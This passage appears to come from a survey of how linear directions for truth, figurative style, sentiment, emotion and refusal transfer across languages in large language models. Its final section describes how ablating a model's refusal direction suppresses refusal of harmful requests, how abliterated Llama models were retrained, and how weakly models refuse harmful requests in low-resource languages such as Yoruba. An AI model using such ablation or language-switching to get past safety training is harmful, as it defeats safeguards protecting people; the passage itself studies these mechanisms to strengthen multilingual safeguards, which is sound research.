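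Alvi and colleagues describe this as transfer between languages, but their description of the experiment doesn't specify which language the detector was trained on for each score. The decline could mean that a detector works less well in a new language or that Amharic activations contain less information about truth. The near-perfect English scores on their second benchmark, TriviaQA, may partly reflect differences in style, because the true answers came from a reference list and the false ones from another language model.

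*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) used linear probes, so its results bear more directly on truth directions. Code-mixing means combining two languages in one sentence, as many Hindi speakers do when they write "Hinglish". Singh made artificial Hinglish by replacing up to about 40% of the content words in Hindi questions and their source passages with English translations. Singh applied the probes to the model's activations at the last token of its answer.

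| Model | Trained on English | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

All the scores are for Hinglish. When the probes instead read the last token before the answer, those trained on English scored 0.876 to 0.917 and those trained on Hindi scored 0.939 to 0.953. Averaged over both positions, English probes scored 0.034 below Hinglish probes, and Hindi probes scored 0.010 above them.

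The advantage of the Hindi probes is probably overstated, because Singh made the Hinglish test questions from the same Hindi questions used to train the probes. The labels are a more serious problem. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and by this measure Mistral-7B answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly. A correct answer written in English would share few words with a Hindi reference and count as a hallucination. The probes might then partly detect the answer's language, which could also explain why they scored higher in Hindi and Hinglish than in English.

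### Changing the language or changing the task

Azizian and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using seven English question sets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly, but the probes for two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. The best combination of the other six directions did not match a probe trained on the target task.

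"Orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine of 0.4 is far above chance in the main model's 3,584 dimensions. Noise alone can also lower the cosine between probe weights, as Said and colleagues found with two halves of one English dataset. The loss of performance is stronger evidence that the tasks differ, because a noisy probe would also do badly on its own task.

*CrossHallu* also tested a change of dataset within Arabic, which allows a direct comparison with a change of language. Detectors trained on HalluScore, a set of questions written for Arabic, lost 0.07 on average when tested on the Arabic TruthfulQA. Detectors trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA and tested on HalluScore scored 0.02 higher than those trained on HalluScore itself. Changing the language reduced scores more, by 0.12 to 0.13. But both Arabic datasets consist of short factual questions, so the task changed much less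 than it does between general knowledge and arithmetic. The loss from changing the language also depended on the test. Detectors trained on English TruthfulQA and tested on HalluScore lost only 0.03, although both the language and the dataset had changed.

No study here compares the effect of changing the language with the effect of a large change of task in the same models. A probe for geographical facts may well transfer better from English to Portuguese than from geography to arithmetic within English, but the results so far don't show this.

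### One direction, a rotated one or several

Results from the smaller models don't fit a single truth direction that works unchanged in every language. In Llama-3B, the read-out that separates true from false English claims fails almost completely in Arabic, but a rotation restores most of its performance. In Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, the English read-out works nearly as well in other languages, which suggests that true and false claims differ in a similar way across languages by the final layer. The truth directions for different languages could still diverge in earlier layers.

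RoSh's experimental results suggest that truth has a similar position relative to other content in each language. The researchers fitted the rotation to the claims' activations without using their labels, and it still improved the separation of true from false. If each language represented truth independently of its other content, aligning that content would not help. The results don't show how far the truth direction turns between languages, because RoSh can correct for large and small turns alike. It perfectly aligns the perpendicular English and Arabic directions in the invented example, and it would do the same for directions 20 degrees apart.

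Within one language, truth seems to involve several directions, which vary with negation and probably with the type of task. Languages may share the arrangement of these directions more closely than they share any single direction. To test this, researchers would need to estimate difference-in-means directions in each language, from affirmative and negated claims on at least two kinds of task, and apply them unchanged to the other languages. They could then use the split-half agreement of each direction to separate the effects of language, task and noise.

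## Sentiment, emotion and style: transfer of steering vectors

Researchers have studied truth directions mainly through a model's true-or-false answers and its activations. Sentiment, emotion and style are visible in the text a model writes, so researchers can add a steering vector computed from one language while the model writes in another, then count how often the intended quality appears.

Early work of this kind used English. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues looked for sentiment in language models with a linear probe, a clustering method and a procedure that swaps parts of activations between prompts. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues report in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) that these methods found similar directions. A simpler technique, activation addition, subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love",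 for example, and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes. Most of the evidence on whether such a vector also works in Javanese or Bengali dates from 2026.

### Figures of speech in six languages

Idioms are a hard case for transfer because their wording is usually specific to one language. Liu and colleagues, whose shared and language-specific directions for figurative writing were discussed earlier, also steered text in each language with every other language's vector. They used English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, with up to 500 figurative examples for each direction. The models again continued image captions, and the prompt didn't mention figures of speech. They tested 102 pairings on each of four models, for 408 comparisons, each based on about 500 captions.

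| Figure of speech | Rate without steering | Rate with another language's vector | Significant increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% | 93 of 120 |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% | 72 of 120 |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% | 58 of 120 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10 of 48 |
| All | 12.1% | 20.4% | 233 of 408 |

Only six comparisons showed a significant decrease. But metaphor accounts for about 61% of the total gain, and steering barely affected sarcasm. The average gain also varied by model, from 3.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.4 in Ministral-3-8B to 11.4 in Qwen3-8B and 12.0 in Qwen3-32B.

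Vectors from other languages sometimes worked better than the language's own. In Qwen3-8B, the German vectors raised the average rate in German from 7.8% to 20.2%, while vectors from other languages raised it to 27.2%. In Italian, the rate was higher with Italian vectors (23.2%) than with vectors from other languages (16.4%).

The vectors did not introduce foreign wording. When steered with a Spanish idiom vector, Llama continued an English caption about a young baseball player with "grinned from ear to ear", an ordinary English idiom. The vector apparently made idioms more likely, and the model used one from the language it was writing in.

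### Building and removing the shared part

A high cosine between two languages' vectors doesn't show which part of them changes the text. Suppose each language's vector is 0.8 g + 0.6 s_L, where the shared component g and the language-specific components s_L all have length 1 and are perpendicular. Any two languages' vectors then have a cosine of 0.64, whichever component affects the model's output. If only g affects it, the average of five other languages' vectors should work better than the language's own vector, because averaging shrinks the language-specific parts. Rescaled to length 1, the average contains 0.95 of g, compared with 0.80 in the native vector. If only s_L affects the output, the average should do nothing, and the native vector should work better after g is removed and the remainder is rescaled to length 1.

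Liu and colleagues' tests can distinguish these cases. The average of the other languages' vectors matched or beat the native vector in most cases, while the remainder was weaker in every case. They rescaled the remainder to length 1 before steering, which made it larger than it was inside the native vector, so its weaker effect is more convincing.

The results for metaphor in Qwen3-8B show how much the languages vary. The figures are changes from unsteered writing, in percentage points.

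| Language | Own vector | Average of other languages | Remainder of own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +29.6 | +53.8 | −7.6 |
| Spanish | +15.0 | +46.6 | −8.8 |
| German | +15.0 | +45.0 | −1.4 |
| Chinese | +37.2 | +39.6 | +30.4 |
| Italian | +55.8 | +27.8 | +48.0 |
| Bengali | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.2 |

The English, Spanish and German results fit the prediction for a shared component. Italian looks more like the opposite case, since the remainder kept most of the effect. However, that remainder may not be specific to the Italian language. The English and Spanish metaphors came from the same collection, while the Italian ones came from an archive built by a neurolinguistics laboratory, so a feature of that archive would count as language-specific.

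The languages may also share something broader than metaphor or irony. In the English and Chinese test mentioned earlier, averages built from the wrong figures of speech raised the rate by 6.7 points, compared with 9.2 for the matching average. The matching average did better by about 5 points in the two Qwen models but had almost no advantage in Llama and Ministral, where the shared component could be a general push towards expressive writing.

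In a pilot by Liu and colleagues, metaphor vectors transferred between Chinese and English even when the sentences were matched in meaning, which makes a difference in topic a less likely explanation for the transfer. A language model wrote 50 pairs per language, each with a metaphorical and a literal sentence, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally." In Qwen3-8B, the vector from the Chinese pairs raised the rate of metaphor in English from 30% to 83%, and the vector from the English pairs raised it in Chinese from 49% to 83%. The language model that wrote the pairs also judged the results, which may have biased them towards the kind of metaphor it produces.

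These tests show which part of a steering vector can change the text, but only an ablation could show whether the model uses that part when it writes a metaphor unprompted.

### Languages that supply vectors and languages that respond

In these experiments, the vector comes from the source language and the model writes in the target language. The table gives Liu and colleagues' average gains for each language as source and as target, in percentage points, for the three figures of speech available in all six languages.

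| Language | Qwen3-8B, as source | Qwen3-8B, as target | Ministral-3-8B, as source | Ministral-3-8B, as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | −0.7 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| German | 6.7 | 19.4 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

Bengali supplied the most effective vectors in both models, yet Qwen3-8B hardly responded to steering when writing in Bengali. German was the weakest source in Qwen3-8B and one of the most responsive targets. Part of this contrast comes from how the averages are computed, because no language is steered with its own vector. Bengali's average as a source therefore leaves out Bengali, the least responsive target, while German's includes it. If each gain is the sum of a source effect and a target effect, correcting for this only reduces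 the gap between Bengali and German as sources in Qwen3-8B from 15.9 points to 12.4.

How well a target language responds to steering seems to depend partly on whether the model can produce the figure of speech in that language, because a vector can't add an ability that the later layers lack. When Liu and colleagues asked for the figure of speech directly, Qwen3-8B produced it in 20.8% of Bengali cases and in 62.5% to 65.9% of English, Spanish and German ones, and those three languages also responded best to steering. Ministral produced it in 61.1% of Bengali cases, and Bengali responded better to steering in Ministral than in Qwen3-8B.

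It is less clear what makes a language a good source. Bengali's success shows that a model can extract a usable direction from text in a language even if it struggles to write figuratively in that language. The Bengali datasets may also contain unusually clear or vivid examples. Translating the same examples into every language would separate the two explanations, although many idioms would lose their figurative meaning.

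A failed transfer has at least two possible causes, which are the vector itself and how the model writes the target language. If the Bengali vector fails in Bengali but works in German, the vector is sound and the problem is how the model writes Bengali. Testing only English vectors would not reveal this.

### Sentiment vectors from word lists

Labelled sentences are scarce in most languages, so Laurent and colleagues built sentiment vectors from single words and short phrases. They kept the most and least pleasant words from an English lexicon that people had rated for pleasantness, and used automatic translations of these words into ten other languages. The English vector was the difference in means between the pleasant and unpleasant English words, and the multilingual vector pooled the words from all eleven languages.

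Steering with the whole vector often produced gibberish. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to select the layers and coordinates that best separated pleasant from unpleasant words, and changed only those. Each model then continued 1,000 neutral prompts per language, such as "He turned on the computer", once steered towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the prompt's language. The table shows success rates with the English vector, then with the multilingual one.

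| Languages | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Chinese, Japanese | 88.2%, 87.0% | 41.8%, 40.7% | 43.8%, 42.8% |
| Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | 69.3%, 71.8% | 20.9%, 23.4% | 25.1%, 26.5% |
| Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese | 39.3%, 41.3% | 5.6%, 5.9% | 7.2%, 6.6% |

The choice of vector mattered far less than the choice of model. The multilingual vector was significantly better for the middle group in all three models, but for the lowest group only in Gemma. Its largest advantages in Gemma were 6.0 points in Basque, 4.5 in Icelandic and 4.3 in Hausa. The multilingual vector always included words from the target language, so these gains might come from those words and not from combining languages. Leaving the target language out of the pool, as Liu and colleagues did, would have shown which.

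Qwen3's success rate in Chinese fell from 53.4% with the English vector to 48.0% with the multilingual one. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese, which they think makes its Chinese representations less responsive to a vector that mixes languages. The comparison gives little support for that explanation, because the English vector worked better than one that included Chinese words. The researchers extracted a purely Chinese vector to study its geometry but did not steer with it.

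The cosines between languages were high in every model but did not predict steering success. Averaged over layers, the English and Javanese vectors had a cosine of 0.983 in Gemma, 0.968 in Llama and 0.912 in Qwen. The English vector succeeded in Javanese 37.8% of the time in Gemma, 4.7% in Llama and 10.2% in Qwen, so Llama did worse than Qwen despite its higher cosine. Only 29.9% of Llama's continuations stayed in Javanese, a problem that no sentiment direction could have corrected.

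These cosines deserve less weight for two other reasons. First, the word lists are translations of one another, so the vectors also share any other differences between the pleasant and unpleasant words in the original lexicon. Second, the cosines appear to cover all coordinates, while steering changed only the selected ones. In Gemma, the full vector's length peaked at over 10,000 and the selected part's at about 500. If those peaks are representative, the selected coordinates hold about 0.25% of the vector's squared length, and two languages could differ completely in those coordinates without noticeably lowering the overall cosine.

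The English vector was also longer than the multilingual one, and at high strength it more often reduced other languages to repetition or nonsense. Laurent and colleagues describe the shorter multilingual vector as a consensus that dampens the English signal. Cancellation between languages can't explain much of the difference in length, because the average of two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.98 is only 0.5% shorter than either. More likely, pleasant and unpleasant words lie closer together in the other languages, so pooling the languages brings the pleasant and unpleasant averages closer.

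A test on Hausa in Gemma checked whether vector length explained the multilingual advantage. Shortening the English vector to match the multilingual one raised its success rate from 54.6% to 56.1%, or to 56.5% when it also used the layers and coordinates chosen for the multilingual vector. The multilingual vector reached 58.9%. Its remaining advantage was statistically significant when only sentiment was measured, but not on the stricter measure that also required the output to be in Hausa. A small difference in direction may therefore matter even between nearly parallel vectors, though the evidence comes from one language and one model.

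### Judging the text in each language

Both studies relied on language models to judge thousands of outputs, and those judges were less accurate in languages with less training text. Liu and colleagues tested their judge on examples that people had already labelled. Its F1 score, which falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms, was between 75.8% and 87.0% in Bengali and between 86% and 99.5% in the five other languages. Missed metaphors could explain some of the weak response when Bengali was the target. They wouldn't affect the results when Bengali was the source, because the judge then read text in other languages.

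A person also checked 800 of Qwen3-8B's English and Chinese outputs without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with 93.5% of those labels. No one checked steered text in the other four languages this way.

Laurent and colleagues had one person check 150 of the judge's decisions in English and a native speaker check 150 in Javanese. The English checker agreed with the judge 96.7% of the time, and the Javanese checker 78.0%. Of the 50 Javanese texts that the judge called positive, the native speaker considered seven negative and seven neutral. A difference of one or two points between vectors in Javanese therefore means little.

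Steering can produce the intended style but make the text less coherent. Liu and colleagues rated how coherently each output followed its caption, on a scale from 0 to 4. With vectors from other languages, the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs scoring below 2 rose from 1.5% to 20.9%. The share that scored at least 2 and had the intended figure of speech still rose, from 8.5% to 17.9%. Vectors from the same language reduced coherence about as much, so the loss comes mainly from steering itself. In a test on English metaphor, doubling the steering strength lowered average coherence from 3.93 to 0.94 and produced fewer metaphors.

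Laurent and colleagues did not measure fluency. Their language check would miss a clumsy sentence in correct Javanese, but it does catch some failures. With the English vector, Gemma's Javanese continuations had the intended sentiment 62.5% of the time but stayed in Javanese only 66.0% of the time.

### Function vectors for recognising emotion

A function vector represents a task, such as naming the emotion in a sentence, rather than a feeling or style. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It starts from prompts with worked examples, because a model often infers the task from them. Only some of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, pass on information about the task.

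To find those heads, the experimenter shuffles the answers in the worked examples so that the model can no longer infer the task. One head's output is then replaced with its average output on intact prompts, and the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer is that head's effect:

effect = average of [p(correct, head replaced) − p(correct)]

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects:

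v = Σ ā_h

Adding v to the residual stream should make the model perform the task without any worked examples.

In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected 20 attention heads using a simple word-extraction task. They then averaged the heads' outputs on emotion prompts in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian to get one vector per language. They added each vector while the model labelled sentences in all five languages, and measured F1 averaged over the emotions, which included joy, fear and anger.

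Without worked examples or a function vector, Qwen3-8B averaged 33.1% across the five languages. It averaged 55.3% with each language's own vector and 54.3% with vectors from the other languages, so using another language's vector lowered the average by only about one point. In German, the model scored slightly higher with the English vector (44.1%) than with the German one (41.9%).

Xue and colleagues also tried misleading prompts that listed colours and nations among the possible answers. The model then scored 2.2% on average, and in one case answered "yellow" for a sentence about fear. Native vectors raised the average to 49.0%, and vectors from other languages to 47.6%.

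Much of this improvement may come from a change in the form of the model's answers. The test counted only the first token the model produced, so a vector that steered the model towards emotion words would raise the score even if the model recognised emotions no better. The vector would still transfer between languages, but it would be transferring an instruction about the task, not necessarily the concepts of joy or fear.

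The function vectors from different languages had cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared representation of the task. But a function vector is a sum of averages with nothing subtracted, unlike a difference-in-means direction, so anything these heads write at the end of every prompt, whatever the task, stays in the vector and raises the cosine. Comparing the emotion vectors with function vectors for an unrelated task would show how much of the similarity is specific to emotion. The transfer scores are better evidence because they measure the vectors' effects.

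Adding function vectors to prompts that already had worked examples helped less. The score rose by an average of 2.6 points across 25 language pairings. It did not rise in four of them, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. For example, adding the German vector to German examples lowered the score on English sentences from 61.6% to 60.2%.

### Emotion spaces

Emotions can also keep the same arrangement across languages, with anger near fear and far from happiness. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) derived a reference arrangement from neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten to express different emotions. They applied singular value decomposition to the activations for these sentences to find the directions of greatest variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions.

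They then compared this arrangement with eight collections of human writing in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. For each emotion, they measured the cosine between its average positions in the two sets. The mean cosine for English and non-English text was 0.84 for both in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.93 and 0.94 respectively in the instruction-tuned version. Only the base version of OLMo-2 showed a noticeable gap between English (0.88) and non-English text (0.83).

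The distances between emotions were less stable than their directions. The instruction-tuned OLMo-2 severely stretched or compressed these distances in 51% of layers for other languages and almost as many (47%) for English. The collections also differed in genre, from Reddit comments to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century German plays, so it is hard to attribute the remaining differences to language.

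Reichman and colleagues also trained a small network for each emotion to shift activations within this space. The shift raised the share of texts for which Ministral named the target emotion from 10% to 91% in English and from 11% to 79% in other languages. Llama's rates after the shift were similar for English and other languages, at 83% and 84%. These rates are much higher than those for figurative writing, but they measure how the model labels a text's emotion, which is also what the training rewarded. They are weak evidence of how the model would write. In one of the few rewritten examples, steering towards fear changed the opening of a French sentence from "I knew" to "I fear" and left the rest unchanged, which made the sentence ungrammatical.

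## Refusal directions across safety-aligned languages

Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests, often with a stock opening such as "Sorry, I cannot". In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that, in English, this behaviour depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. This refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones. Removing the activations' component along it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding the direction made models refuse harmless ones. The single direction is a simplification. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) examined refusals in general contexts, beyond those that safety training produces, and found that even five dimensions did not fully capture them in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

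If the refusal direction were universal, a direction estimated in Thai or German would control refusal in other languages about as well as one estimated in English. Models could still refuse more often in some languages than in others, because the direction alone doesn't determine how far a harmful request moves the activation along it, or how far the activation has to move before the model refuses.

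### Fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues tested universality with PolyRefuse, a dataset they built by machine-translating English requests into 13 languages. The harmful requests came from three safety collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For each language, they estimated directions from 128 requests of each kind, used separate requests to choose among them, and tested the result on 572 harmful requests. They estimated the directions only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse, judging by the probabilities of its first token:

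refusal score = log P(typical refusal opening) − log P(any other opening)

A score below zero means that the model is more likely to begin its answer some other way.

Before intervening, they measured how often three models complied with the harmful requests. They translated non-English requests and answers back into English so that WildGuard, an automatic classifier, could label them. The table shows six of the 14 languages.

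| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They give no fixed cut-off, and they count Thai as safety-aligned although Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21% of the Thai requests. Yoruba is the only language they single out as misaligned, so any conclusion about misaligned languages rests on one example.

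Removing the English direction increased compliance substantially in every safety-aligned language, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect in the three models in the table, with compliance near or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Adding a direction reduced compliance. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. German and Thai directions worked about as well as English ones. These results favour the universal hypothesis over the English-centric one, because German and Thai directions affect compliance in English as well as the reverse.

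Wang and colleagues found that removing the English refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B cut the share of Yoruba requests that the model refused from 43% to 13%, and adding it raised that share from 42% to 72%. The refusals that occur in Yoruba seem to depend on the same direction as refusals in English. The paper's conclusion that the direction transfers only between safety-aligned languages therefore seems too strict.

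### How similar the directions have to be

A near-total loss of refusal doesn't show that two languages' directions are identical. Suppose harmful and harmless requests in one language differ by 1 unit along that language's own refusal direction, which the later layers read. Removing another language's direction, with cosine c to the first, leaves

1 − c²

of that difference. At a cosine of 0.95 this is 0.10, and at 0.80 it is 0.36. If the model needs at least half the original difference to refuse, refusal disappears in both cases, and would do so for any cosine above 0.71. The intervention thus shows substantial overlap but can't distinguish nearly parallel directions from ones that share only part of their length.

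Cosine similarity gives a more graded measure. Wang and colleagues compared the direction chosen for each language with difference-in-means vectors from the other languages, at every layer and at several token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was consistently high and peaked near layer 12. Part of that peak comes from the comparison method, which kept the chosen direction fixed while varying the layer of the other language's vector. The similarity was highest at the layer the chosen direction came from. Activations change from layer to layer, so comparing English with itself would probably produce a peak there too.

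The data may also raise the cosines, because harmful requests differ from everyday instructions in topic and tone as well as in harmfulness, and these differences remain in translation. Keeping only requests that the model tends to refuse also makes the samples more alike. The interventions are stronger evidence because they change whether a model refuses, which a shared topic component would not obviously do.

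### Parallel directions, unequal separation

The same models comply with harmful requests more often outside English, even though the refusal direction is shared across languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests. The two classes can differ in the same direction in English and German but overlap more in German, which would give the model a weaker signal to act on.

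They measured separation with the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For request i, let a_i be its average distance from the other requests in its own class, and b_i its average distance from the requests in the other class. Its score is

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

A language's score is the average over all its requests. It approaches 1 when the classes are compact and far apart, is near 0 when they overlap, and is negative when requests lie closer to the wrong class.

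| Model | English | German | Thai | Yoruba | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. But across the other languages, the scores don't track compliance. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, although its score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22). Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that form a compact cluster but lie close to the harmless ones.

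An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose harmless requests lie at 0 and 1 along the refusal direction and harmful ones at 4 and 5. The silhouette score is 0.75. In a second language every distance is a quarter as large, so the harmless requests lie at 0 and 0.25 and the harmful ones at 1 and 1.25. The score is still 0.75, because it depends only on ratios of distances. If the later layers produce a refusal for any request above 3, the model refuses both harmful requests in the first language and neither in the second.

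A silhouette score can also be low when harmful and harmless requests are easy to separate. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, and the two kinds of request differ by 10 on average along one of them. A probe along that dimension separates them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but the silhouette score over all dimensions is only about 0.02. The low German score in Llama could therefore reflect variation unrelated to refusal.

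Wang and colleagues also report evidence that depends less on the silhouette score. In plots of the activations, harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones they refused. Shifting the activations of the answered harmful requests by the average difference between the two harmful groups made the models refuse nearly all of them. The opposite shift changed the outcome for only 20% to 70% of the refused requests. An activation's position between the groups therefore affects whether the model refuses, whether or not the groups form distinct clusters.

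### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found these two steps at different token positions, as described earlier, and tested whether their directions have different effects. The researchers took harmless instructions such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. A model that judges the request harmless should answer "No", which is also a typical way to refuse.

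When the model was asked whether a request could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction made it answer that it could, while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". The first direction changed the model's judgement of the request, and the second pushed it towards the words of a refusal. The two directions can therefore have opposite effects on the answer to the same question, even though both make a model refuse an ordinary instruction.

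The paper also found that harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. If many kinds of harm lead to a similar refusal signal in English, then similar refusal signals in English and Thai may come from a shared final step. Their similarity would not establish that the model represents the harms themselves the same way in both languages.

Wang and colleagues extract their directions at the template tokens after the request, where refusal is more prominent, and describe their analysis as downstream of harm recognition. Their examples can't fully separate refusal from harm recognition, because the harmful requests are also the ones the model tends to refuse. Languages in which a model answers many harmful requests offer a better test.

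*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages and uses the same three models. It groups the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven mid-resource ones, and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones.

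They then estimated one direction from all ten high-resource languages together and measured how far each request lay along it. In most of the 23 languages, including several in which the models refused few harmful requests, this score ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85. But scores in low-resource languages were lower overall, so fewer harmful requests reached the range associated with refusal. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it.

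Aziz and colleagues present this as a correction to the explanation that low-resource languages lack separation between classes. The two sets of measurements are compatible, since the silhouette score can be low even when ranking along one direction is accurate, but they suggest different causes. The model needs better representations if the classes overlap, whereas a different cut-off may be enough if the scores have only shifted. One or two labelled examples per class in the target language often improved a classifier that used the high-resource direction, which supports the explanation that the scores have shifted.

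It is less certain that the direction represents harmfulness. Aziz and colleagues read it at the final token, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found mainly refusal. A harmful request that the model answers can still lie slightly closer to refusal than a harmless one, which would be enough for a high AUROC. The harmless examples are again ordinary instructions, so the score may also reflect how dangerous the topics sound. A harder test would use harmless requests on those topics, translated into each language.

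Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to identify harmful requests and strengthened the refusal direction for those requests. The failures that remained differed by model. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered, so the problem was mostly in distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had correctly identified 68% of the harmful requests that the model still answered, so the problem was mostly in turning that information into a refusal, even with the direction added.

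Languages therefore appear to share both steps in part. A direction from other languages can rank requests by harmfulness and cause refusal, but the score threshold for refusal transfers less well.

### Removing and relearning refusal in Europe

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) provide an indirect check in 12 European languages. They took 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed and trained them to refuse again. They paired a refusal with a harmful answer in each training example and rewarded the model for favoring the refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

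| Language | 8B, direction removed | 8B, retrained in English | 8B, retrained in all 12 | 70B, direction removed | 70B, retrained in English | 70B, retrained in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 81.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| German | 26.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 49.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Polish | 79.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 73.3 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
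| Average of 12 | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

The original instruction-tuned models gave harmful answers in 10.3% of cases (8B) and 3.0% (70B). The models without the direction had higher rates in every language, which fits a shared refusal mechanism, but the size of the increase varied widely. Without the direction, the 8B model's rate was 26% in German and 79% in Polish. This gap is limited evidence that the directions differ, because Krasnodębska and colleagues did not estimate directions in each language, and language models wrote the test requests separately in each language, so the German and Polish requests are not translations of each other. An answer that neither refuses nor contains anything harmful also counts as safe.

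The conclusion in the paper's abstract, that retraining refusal only in English is insufficient for other languages, holds mainly for the larger model. After English-only training, that model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. In the smaller model, English-only training did slightly better on average than 12-language training. The 12-language set also had 12 times as many examples, so its advantage in the larger model may come partly from the amount of training.

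Even the weaker results show strong transfer, since a few thousand English examples removed most harmful answers in languages absent from the training set. However, the original models had learned to refuse in these languages before other developers removed the refusal direction. English retraining may have restored an existing mechanism, which is easier than creating one.

### Strengthening refusal without refusing everything

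If languages share a refusal direction, developers could use English data to strengthen safeguards in other languages. BabelSteering, a method that Stein and colleagues published in August 2026, does this with English steering vectors. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (2026) reports that the method raises refusal rates without retraining the model. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) applies the same idea to four African languages.

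A higher refusal rate alone does not show that such a method works, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. The fall to 0% compliance in Gemma-2-9B has the same limitation, since it was measured only on harmful requests. The test also needs to measure the false-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Aziz and colleagues measured both rates. Their method adds the high-resource direction when a classifier labels a request harmful, and removes the component along that direction when the classifier labels the request harmless. They compared it with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer. The table shows averages over three models and six low-resource languages. "Local examples" means 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.

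| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| Aziz and colleagues, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| Aziz and colleagues, with local examples | 67.2% | 12.7% |
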